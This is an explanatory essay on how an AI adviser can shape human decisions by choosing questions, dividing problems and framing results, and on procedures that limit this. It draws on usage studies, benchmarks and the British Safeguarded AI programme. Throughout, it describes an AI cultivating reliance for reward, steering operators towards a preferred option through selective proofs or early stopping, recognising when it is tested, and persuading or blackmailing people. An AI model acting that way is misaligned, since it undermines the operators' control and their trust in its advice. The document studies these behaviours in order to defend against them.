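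Oberman considers an AI that is rewarded for the user's approval in each round. Building reliance gives up some reward early in exchange for more later, so it is worthwhile only if the relationship lasts long enough. In his worked example, the AI does best by never cultivating reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds, but cultivating it becomes the best strategy at sixteen. A developer who tested only the shorter sessions would miss this behavior.

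He also warns that a small influence at each step doesn't rule out a large total loss. If the person cares about roughly the next 100 steps, his general upper bound on the loss from a 1% influence per step equals everything the person could lose, though the actual loss may be far smaller. He calls the model a "caricature." It leaves out people who use advice to form a different plan of their own, as a competent operator often would.

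Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, using simulations of advisers that neither lie nor coerce. When these advisers could affect what the simulated people valued, they drastically changed those people's goals, even when the advisers' influence was 10 to 100 times weaker than the other influences. The simulated people are simple learning programs, so the results demonstrate a mechanism but can't be used to predict how quickly real people would change.

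### What researchers have observed in use

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) is the largest study of how AI affects its users' control over their own lives. It analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest for three dangers: that users would come to believe something false, hand over their moral judgments, or let the AI take personal decisions for them. The ratings used a four-level scale, and in a validation set more than 95% of them were within one level of a human's.

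The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because they couldn't see what users valued or what users did next. A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and the other two severe risks were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018%, signs that the user had acted against their own values. Some users, for example, sent messages the AI had drafted and immediately regretted it. These figures are probably too low, because few people return to a chatbot to report that they regret its advice. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean about 76,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs.

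Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software. The low rate for software is only weak reassurance for the grid operator, because the rating scheme put technical help in the lowest category for handing over decisions and had no category for an AI that chooses which questions a user considers. The study also didn't compare users with similar people who had a neutral adviser, so its rates can't be used to work out how much the AI changed users' decisions.

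Users typically asked for confirmation or instructions and the AI supplied them, so most of the problems also don't look like steering by an AI with its own goal. But in a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risks got a larger share of positive ratings than average. Developers who train models on such ratings could therefore unintentionally create a preference for this behaviour.

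A later study, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), gives a more favourable picture. It examined 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026 and classed 72% as led by the human with the AI assisting. The share of conversations in which users took the AI's work unchanged fell from 21% for trivial tasks to 13% for the most serious ones.

Those users were examining what the AI gave them, which protects well against bad answers. But most of them described their goals vaguely, and in 41% of conversations they asked for the whole result at once, leaving the AI to divide up the work. They made more precise requests when the stakes were higher, but they broke the most serious tasks into steps slightly less often than the next most serious ones. So people can be firmly in charge of a conversation by this study's standard while the AI decides how to split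 the problem.

Asking users how much control they have may not help either. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), an ethnographic study of 51 people who use chatbots daily, found that they consistently associated AI with having more control over their lives. This perceived control often outweighed their concerns about accuracy. According to the study, feeling more capable may not mean having more power or lasting ability.

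Researchers can also test the AI directly. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models on 500 simulated user requests for each of six behaviours. Another model, o3, marked each response out of ten, deducting points for specific faults, and the researchers converted the averages into percentages.

| What the model should do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ask about missing information that matters | 24% |
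| Respect the user's unusual values | 42% |
| Correct a false statement the user didn't ask about | 40% |
| Leave important life decisions to the user | 39% |
| Help a student learn without giving the answer | 34% |
| Decline to act as a partner or a personal professional | 33% |

The first row is the most relevant to the choice of questions. A model that doesn't ask what the user needs has to guess, and so decides part of the agenda itself. Four of the latest models scored between 62% and 81% here, much better than older ones. On important decisions, developers' averages ranged from 18% for xAI to 60% for Anthropic. A typical response expressed hesitation but still recommended a course of action. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at respecting unusual values, such as a strong preference for palindromes over money.

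The scores depend on what the researchers regard as good behaviour, and a user who wants a quick recommendation may reasonably disagree with them. The marking was fairly consistent with human opinion, since o3 agreed with the average human rating more closely than individual people did. But every test was a single exchange with an invented user, and none measured whether the response changed a decision. Sturgeon and colleagues discourage treating the scores as an objective measure of agency.

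### Is this any different from a human adviser?

Human advisers have always had this kind of influence. A consultant decides which risks to investigate, and a civil servant chooses which options reach the minister. Much of the evidence on agendas comes from human officials and committee members. Sharma and colleagues compare AI with doctors, who control access to medicines and shape how patients understand their own health. The medical profession manages this power through ethical training and a duty to respect patients' choices. On this view, an AI that proves its answers is an improvement on human advisers, because few consultants can prove what they say.

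This is persuasive for a single decision. A consultant who knew all twelve properties and wanted A could get it installed as reliably as the AI could. But a consultant would rarely know them all in advance. If testing each property took a month, he might know only one that favours A, and his influence would be about 25 points. An AI that can work through all twelve proofs before proposing anything has an influence of 50 points.

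The difference is larger when many people take advice. Suppose 1,000 operators face the same evenly matched choice, and each has a fully informed consultant who steers the decision completely. If the consultants' preferences are independent and evenly divided, about 500 operators will install A, the same as if they had tossed coins. If the operators all consult copies of one AI that prefers A, all 1,000 will install A. The influence on each operator is 50 points in both cases, but only the AI changes how many install A overall. Human advisers can also share a bias, especially if they trained at the same schools or work for the same firm, so the difference is one of degree.

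Copies also make an AI easier to test than a human consultant, who would remember earlier trials. Before anyone relies on a model, engineers can ask it to advise on the same decision 2,500 times, with no memory of the earlier occasions, to find out whether its advice tilts towards one option by two percentage points. The test is informative only if the model behaves the same way in real use, and a model that is good at predicting its users might also recognise when it is being tested.

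## Procedures that limit the influence, and their costs

Running an AI on the same decision thousands of times can reveal a bias in its advice but doesn't remove it. To remove the bias, people have to change who picks the questions, how they divide the problem, who explains the results, or how many AIs take part. The evidence for these procedures comes mostly from arithmetic and human institutions, not from trials with an AI that supplies certificates.

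### Who chooses the questions

People can write every question before the AI sees the problem. The AI then can't choose the questions, though it can still fail to answer them. Yudkowsky's Bob thought such a system might be safe but called it useless. How much usefulness is lost depends on what people already know. Engineers who have studied grid failures for decades can probably write a good list of tests for a familiar type of controller, but for a new type they may never think to ask about sabotage by radio.

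A compromise is to let the AI add questions after people have finished their own list. This keeps some of the benefit, but even a small addition can affect the decision. If the operator draws two of the three properties at random and the AI adds one that only A has, the operator has a 75% chance of installing A. The AI keeps half its influence while picking a third of the questions. The operator could reduce this influence by scoring the AI's questions separately. Finishing the list before seeing the AI's also matters, because the right to amend the AI's list is weak protection.

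Drawing the questions at random from an agreed list stops the AI from choosing among them. But drawing more questions can't remove a slant in the list itself, as the Belgian study of voting advice suggested. If the AI adds four slight variants of a property that only A has to the engineers' twelve properties, a random draw of three gives A a 70% chance of coming out ahead instead of 50%.

The AI must also have no control over the draw, because even a choice between two random draws gives A a 73% chance. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original plan for a British research programme on AI with mathematical guarantees, discusses certificates whose random choices anyone can check against a public source of randomness. The same method would let an auditor confirm that nobody had repeated the draw until they got the result they wanted.

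Choosing questions at random can leave out properties that matter to the operator. A draw of three properties from twelve includes any particular one, such as never disconnecting a hospital, only one time in four. Chance can also favour the wrong controller. If only controller B has nine of the twelve properties and only controller A has the other three, A still wins 13% of random draws. An operator can avoid the worst omissions by always including the most important properties and drawing only the rest at random.

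### Asking the same of every rival and publishing everything

The grid example has so far included another safeguard, which is that the AI must certify each property for both controllers. If B had all twelve properties and A had only three, then without this rule the AI could prove A's three properties and say nothing about B, and a trusting operator would install A. With the rule, the AI could do no better than a three-to-three tie, which would give A a 50% chance of being installed. But in the original example, where each controller has four properties that the other lacks, the AI can follow the rule and still show A winning three to zero. The rule protects the operator best when one option is at least as good as the other in every respect.

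Comparing five controllers under this rule takes five times as many proofs as examining one. Some questions also suit only one design. "Has two separate radio links" is false of any controller that uses cables, even if the cables are safer. The operator can avoid this by asking about results on the grid, such as whether the controller keeps working after any one communication link fails. The list of rivals should also include keeping the present arrangement, but the rule doesn't cover a controller that nobody has listed.

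Suppose instead that the AI must publish every result, including its failed attempts. If it tests all twelve properties in the original example, the operator sees an 8–8 tie and tosses a coin. But if the AI is free to stop early, it can test the properties in random order, publish each result at once and stop as soon as A is ahead. A gets ahead at some point 80% of the time. In the other 20%, the list ends in a tie and the operator tosses a coin, so A's overall chance of being chosen is 90%, although the AI has hidden nothing. The operator can prevent this by fixing the number of tests in advance.

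The table compares these rules for two evenly matched controllers and an AI that prefers A.

| Rule | Chance that the operator installs A |
|---|---|
| The AI chooses all three properties | 100% |
| The AI publishes every result but decides when to stop | 90% |
| The AI chooses one property and draws the other two at random | 75% |
| Random draw of three, after the AI adds four variants to the list | 70% |
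| Random draw of three from the engineers' list | 50% |
| The AI tests all twelve properties and publishes every result | 50% |

A rule about publishing everything also needs a way to find out what the AI tried. The checker can record every certificate it receives, but an AI might work out which properties A has before it submits anything. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 update to the British programme's plan, describes a database for proofs that would keep dead ends and abandoned branches as well as successful paths. This would make failed attempts much easier to audit, but the database could record only work the AI does inside it.

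Full publication produces a lot to read. If an AI tries a thousand approaches for each proof it finds, the operator will need a summary of the failures, and whoever writes it gains influence over how the operator understands them. Even the number of failures alone would help the operator judge what a missing proof means.

### Checking how an AI has divided a problem

Operators have a good reason to let the AI choose how to divide proofs. As *Provably safe systems* explains, a search for a proof of length 2*n* faces about 2²ⁿ candidates, but only 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ if the AI can split the proof into halves and search for each separately. For a proof of 100 binary digits, that means about 2 × 10¹⁵ candidates instead of about 10³⁰. The checker then tests the combined proof, so a bad division can waste time but can't produce a false theorem. Restrictions on how the AI divides a problem are needed only where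 people judge the parts, as the central bank's board did.

The board could vote on inflation directly as well as on the chair's questions about growth. It would then find that two of its three members don't expect prices to rise, although its other answers imply that prices will. The members would know to discuss possible reasons for the conflict, such as whether the bank's model fits the economy. Dietrich's impossibility theorem shows that a better voting method wouldn't remove the need for this discussion. Each member should probably answer the overall question in writing before seeing the smaller questions, so that how the AI divided it can't influence the answer.

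The two votes can conflict even when nobody has manipulated the agenda. In the earlier example of a controller that is safe only if two conditions hold, the votes on the whole and on the parts would disagree about one time in eight when the controller was safe, and about one time in eighteen when only one condition held. A board that investigated every conflict would therefore spend some time on honest disagreements. The board also needs members who can judge the whole question, and with an unfamiliar controller their answers may be little better than guesses.

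Another safeguard is to get two independent divisions of the same problem and compare the results. Suppose an operator rates every condition as 90% likely, whatever its size. If one AI divides the problem into three conditions and another into ten, the two overall estimates will differ widely, and the operator can see that the ratings don't take enough account of how much each condition covers. Two copies of one model may divide the problem in the same way, and then the comparison won't reveal any slant they share.

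A board that votes on premises could use Miyashita's theorem for a more thorough test. It would vote once on the "or" statements and once on the "and" statements. If both votes give the same verdict, then under the theorem's assumptions, no other division would have changed it. In the hospital example the two verdicts differ, so the board would learn that its decision depended on how the AI had presented the problem.

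This test can require a lot of questions. Suppose the hospital has ten backup systems, each with two essential parts, and keeps its power if both parts of any one system work. The "and" version has ten questions, one about each system. The "or" version needs 1,024, one for each way of choosing one part from each system. A board could use the test on a small problem, but on a large one it could compare only a few divisions.

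### Equivalent descriptions and separate writers

When a result has two equivalent framings, an explanation can give both: "In the model, A passes 570 of the 600 tests and fails 30, which are all the tests in which two lines fail at once." The AI then can't choose which framing the reader sees, but the explanation is one clause longer.

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, notes that even if a form asking employees about a pension plan describes the choice both as accepting the plan and as rejecting it, the order of the two descriptions could encourage one answer. A coin toss would at least stop the AI from choosing the order. Koralus also argues that predictable framing effects are rarer than popular books suggest, and that for many choices a wide range of equivalent wordings gives roughly the same results. If so, paired descriptions will often make no difference, but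 they take little enough effort to use anyway.

Pairing doesn't prevent misleading emphasis. For example, it is true that A recovers from every power station failure, but no equivalent statement reveals what happens when power lines fail. A stricter rule would require every explanation to contain enough information to reconstruct the theorem. That is easy for the theorem about A, whose exceptions fit in one phrase, but an explanation of a theorem with fifty unrelated exceptions might become as hard to read as the formal statement.

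The operator could also have someone else write the explanation from the formal statement, without seeing the AI's account. The best evidence for using a human expert is Peters and Chin-Yee's comparison of medical summaries, in which experts overgeneralised much less than the models did. Another language model would be cheaper, but it might change the tone of the results, as the models that Alessa and colleagues tested sometimes did. Unless the second model shares the first AI's preferences, its mistakes should at least not consistently favour the same controller.

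A separate writer needs to understand both formal statements and the explanation's readers, and few people do. The operator also loses some of what the first AI knows, such as which assumption the proof only just satisfies. The writer can ask the AI about this, but each answer gives it another chance to influence the text.

### How Britain tested a referendum question

Testing an explanation on readers before anyone acts on it can reveal problems that its writers missed. For example, the government's bill for Britain's 2016 referendum on European Union membership originally contained the question "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?", with the answers "Yes" and "No". By law, the Electoral Commission, an independent body set up by Parliament, had to report on whether voters would understand the question. Its guidelines also required neutral wording.

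The Electoral Commission (2015) hired a research agency to test the question in five focus groups, 24 long interviews and 65 shorter ones. The Commission also consulted campaigners, academics and experts in plain language. People found the question easy to understand, but some thought it was biased because it mentioned only remaining in the EU and "Yes" was the answer for keeping things as they were. The Commission didn't consider the wording significantly leading, but worried that the perception of bias could make the result seem less legitimate.

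It recommended adding "or leave the European Union" to the end of the question and replacing "Yes" and "No" with "Remain a member of the European Union" and "Leave the European Union". This resembles the remedy of placing both descriptions side by side. Ministers said they would amend the bill to use the new wording, according to BBC News' *EU referendum*.

In 2013 the Commission had tried to write a question that made clear Britain was already a member and kept "Yes" and "No" as the answers, but some perceived bias remained in each version it tested, according to the passage quoted in LSE's *The Electoral Commission's advice to Parliament*. It then offered Parliament two wordings. One became the question in the bill, and the Commission recommended the other in 2015, after it had time to test that wording fully.

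The 2015 research could show why people found a question unfair, but it had too few participants to measure a small effect on votes. The polling company ComRes (2015) did find a small, statistically significant difference in support for staying or leaving when it changed the phrasing. Two groups of about 45 readers would probably be enough to detect a gap of 30 points, like the one in the disease problem, but detecting a gap of five points would take about 1,600 readers in each group.

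Even a careful test can miss effects that appear only after people start using the wording. In *The EU Referendum Bill raises important questions*, Renwick and Hazell accepted that the new question probably wouldn't sway voters either way in the polling station. But they pointed out that "Leave" was more useful than "Remain" as a campaign slogan. Two campaign groups had already put "Leave" in their names, while their main opponent was called Britain Stronger in Europe. They suggested that the Commission could have consulted experts on campaigning or marketing.

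They also found that one side had made much more use of the consultation than the other. Many members of the public sent comments that resembled the submission by the anti-EU party UKIP, while Labour sent no official submission. The Commission knew these responses might not represent public opinion but still considered them seriously. A similar problem could arise if an AI's operator invited comments on a draft explanation and only the supporters of controller A replied.

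This effort was practical in Britain for one question that millions of people would answer. In an earlier test of the question for Scotland's independence referendum, 203 people took part in interviews and 62 in focus groups over about four weeks, according to Ipsos' *Referendum on Scottish Independence*. A grid operator who reads a new explanation every day can't test each one like this, but could test a standard format once and require the AI to use it. The AI should probably not see the detailed results of such tests, because it would learn from them which wordings influence people most.

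### Proposers with opposed aims

Competition between AIs with opposed aims could reduce influence through questions, decomposition and explanation at once. An AI that favors B can ask about properties that A lacks, propose another way to divide the problem, or point out that a report about A omits the 30 failures. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) examines when such competition gives a decision maker more information.

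They extend the model of the prosecutor to several senders. Each sender chooses what to investigate without knowing what it will find, and the receiver sees all the results before acting. If each sender, acting alone, can add to the others' results to produce any more informative set of results that is available, competing senders never leave the receiver with less information than they would by colluding. Otherwise, competition can leave the receiver worse informed.

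Adding a second AI with the opposite goal can correct the operator's mistakes, as the earlier batch of ten controller designs shows. Three of the ten were sound, but the AI persuaded the operator to approve six through its choice of theorem. Suppose a second AI wants designs rejected. It can ask whether each of the six approved designs has a property that all sound designs have and no unsound ones do. The operator then rejects the three unsound designs, which raises the number of rejections from four to seven. Neither AI can gain by adding anything else, and the operator is right about all ten designs.

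If both AIs wanted approvals, neither would have a reason to expose the three unsound designs, so the second AI would add nothing to the first one's theorem. Gentzkow and Kamenica's result guarantees only as much information as the senders would provide by colluding, which may be very little when their aims are the same.

Giving two copies of a model opposite instructions doesn't guarantee that their aims are opposed. If training has given both copies a preference for A, the copy told to argue for B can still choose weak tests. Two AIs may also disagree about A and B but share an interest in preventing people from considering a better third controller or human control. And an AI that can't find the relevant proofs can't add the missing information, whatever its aims.

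Competition can also mislead an operator who has little time. Suppose again that B alone has nine of the twelve properties and A alone has the other three. The operator considers four properties, two chosen by an AI that favours A and two by an AI that favours B. Each controller has two of the four, so the operator tosses a coin and has a 50% chance of installing the worse controller. That chance was only 13% with three properties drawn at random.

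The time limit violates Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition, because the AI that favours B can't show its other seven properties. With six questions, the score would still be level at three all. The operator would need to allow eight, four from each AI, for B to lead by five to three, because the AI that favours A would then have run out of A-only properties. A certified count of all twelve properties would reveal B's advantage immediately, but somebody would have to think to ask for it.

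### Who writes the specifications

Large programmes built on formal guarantees have to decide which of these tasks to give to an AI. *Provably safe systems*, by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, proposes that society should run powerful AI only as code that carries a proof of its own safety, on hardware that will not run code without such a proof. The original plan of the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, was to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI control something like an electricity grid only if a proof showed that the risk stayed within agreed limits.

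| Task | *Provably safe systems* | Safeguarded AI, original plan |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the world mathematically | AI discovers the knowledge and algorithms | AI and experts draft models, which teams of people audit |
| Write the specification | People, with help from AI | AI and experts draft it, and affected groups discuss the acceptable risks |
| Produce the code or controller | AI | AI |
| Find the proof | AI | AI |
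| Check the proof | A simple checker that the AI may not write | A simple checker that is itself formally verified |

Both plans let AI do most of the work where a checker can catch its mistakes, and keep people involved in deciding what to prove. But neither leaves people to write the specification alone. In *Provably safe systems*, AI helps ensure that people have specified every desirable property, and an AI that suggests missing properties is proposing some of what to prove. This help may be essential, because people could easily forget an important property, but it also gives the AI an opportunity to leave one out.

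Elsewhere in their plan, Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI to be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail people, so they want secure hardware, rather than small groups of staff, to enforce the rules for dangerous facilities. They also argue that beliefs and evidence are easy to manipulate and that only mathematical proof is completely trustworthy. But the people who write the specifications have to rely on beliefs and evidence about what needs protecting. They acknowledge part of this problem by calling for "enormous work" on the social design of the rules, and for laws and institutions that can withstand advanced AI.

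Dalrymple pays more attention to who takes part, warning that specifications may not reflect the needs of everyone they affect. Dalrymple's plan funds work on how diverse groups could agree on acceptable risks and decide whether to deploy a system. People have to audit the models, so they must be able to understand the language that describes them. These measures could make it harder for an AI to shape a specification unnoticed, but only if the people involved look for missing questions as well as mistakes.

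The choice of baseline needs the same attention. Dalrymple's example specification limits the chance that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. "Doing nothing" works like the fallback in Romer and Rosenthal's model. If an AI helps to write a model of the grid and overstates how dangerous the grid is without the controller, the model will count more people as certain to be harmed anyway. A more dangerous controller could then meet the specification.

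By 2026, the programme planned an even larger role for AI and described the human role in more detail. Ammann expects large numbers of AI agents to produce models and proofs while a small human team directs and audits them. As the agents do more of the proof work, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to examine these most carefully. The programme wants tools that help people express their goals, reveal hidden assumptions and find cases where a specification gives the wrong result.

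The same tools are meant to show people the decisions they need to make and direct their attention to where it matters most. This is necessary when agents work much faster than people can read, but whatever controls the tools then determines much of what the human team considers. The team could reduce this influence by checking some randomly chosen parts of the work as well as those the tools recommend. It would spend some of its limited time on unimportant details, but it might find a decision that the tools should have shown it. Ammann also acknowledges that how much the programme can gain from AI still depends on how aligned and reliable the systems are.

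### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The programme has changed considerably since 2024. It originally set aside £18 million for a team to develop specialised machine learning. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have selected no team, because he expected ordinary progress in AI to provide many of the necessary abilities soon. ARIA cancelled the selection and moved the money to its mathematical tools.

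ARIA later made cybersecurity the main focus of the programme's applications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency dropped a planned second call for projects on physical systems but let existing projects continue to their scheduled end. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. The £59 million programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. Ammann's plan says that international agreement to use advanced AI only behind gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

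One of the continuing projects, on medicine supply chains, shows how people can help set an agenda. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their processes, and identified promising uses for the technology. Interviewing so many people takes a lot of time, but it can reveal what they need before an AI suggests what to prove.

The move to cybersecurity makes the programme less likely to test how people and AI should divide the work on a disputed specification. As *Provably safe systems* points out, a rule that nobody should gain access to a computer without valid credentials is fairly easy to state formally. Deciding how much risk a grid controller may take to avoid a blackout is much harder, because people disagree about the goal.

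Security work includes testing by people whose aim is opposed to the builders'. The latest version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* invites teams to build software whose main security properties have machine-checked proofs under stated assumptions. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate "red team" attacks each verified system. If the red team is allowed to attack the assumptions as well as the software, it has a reason to look for questions that the builders and their AI left out.
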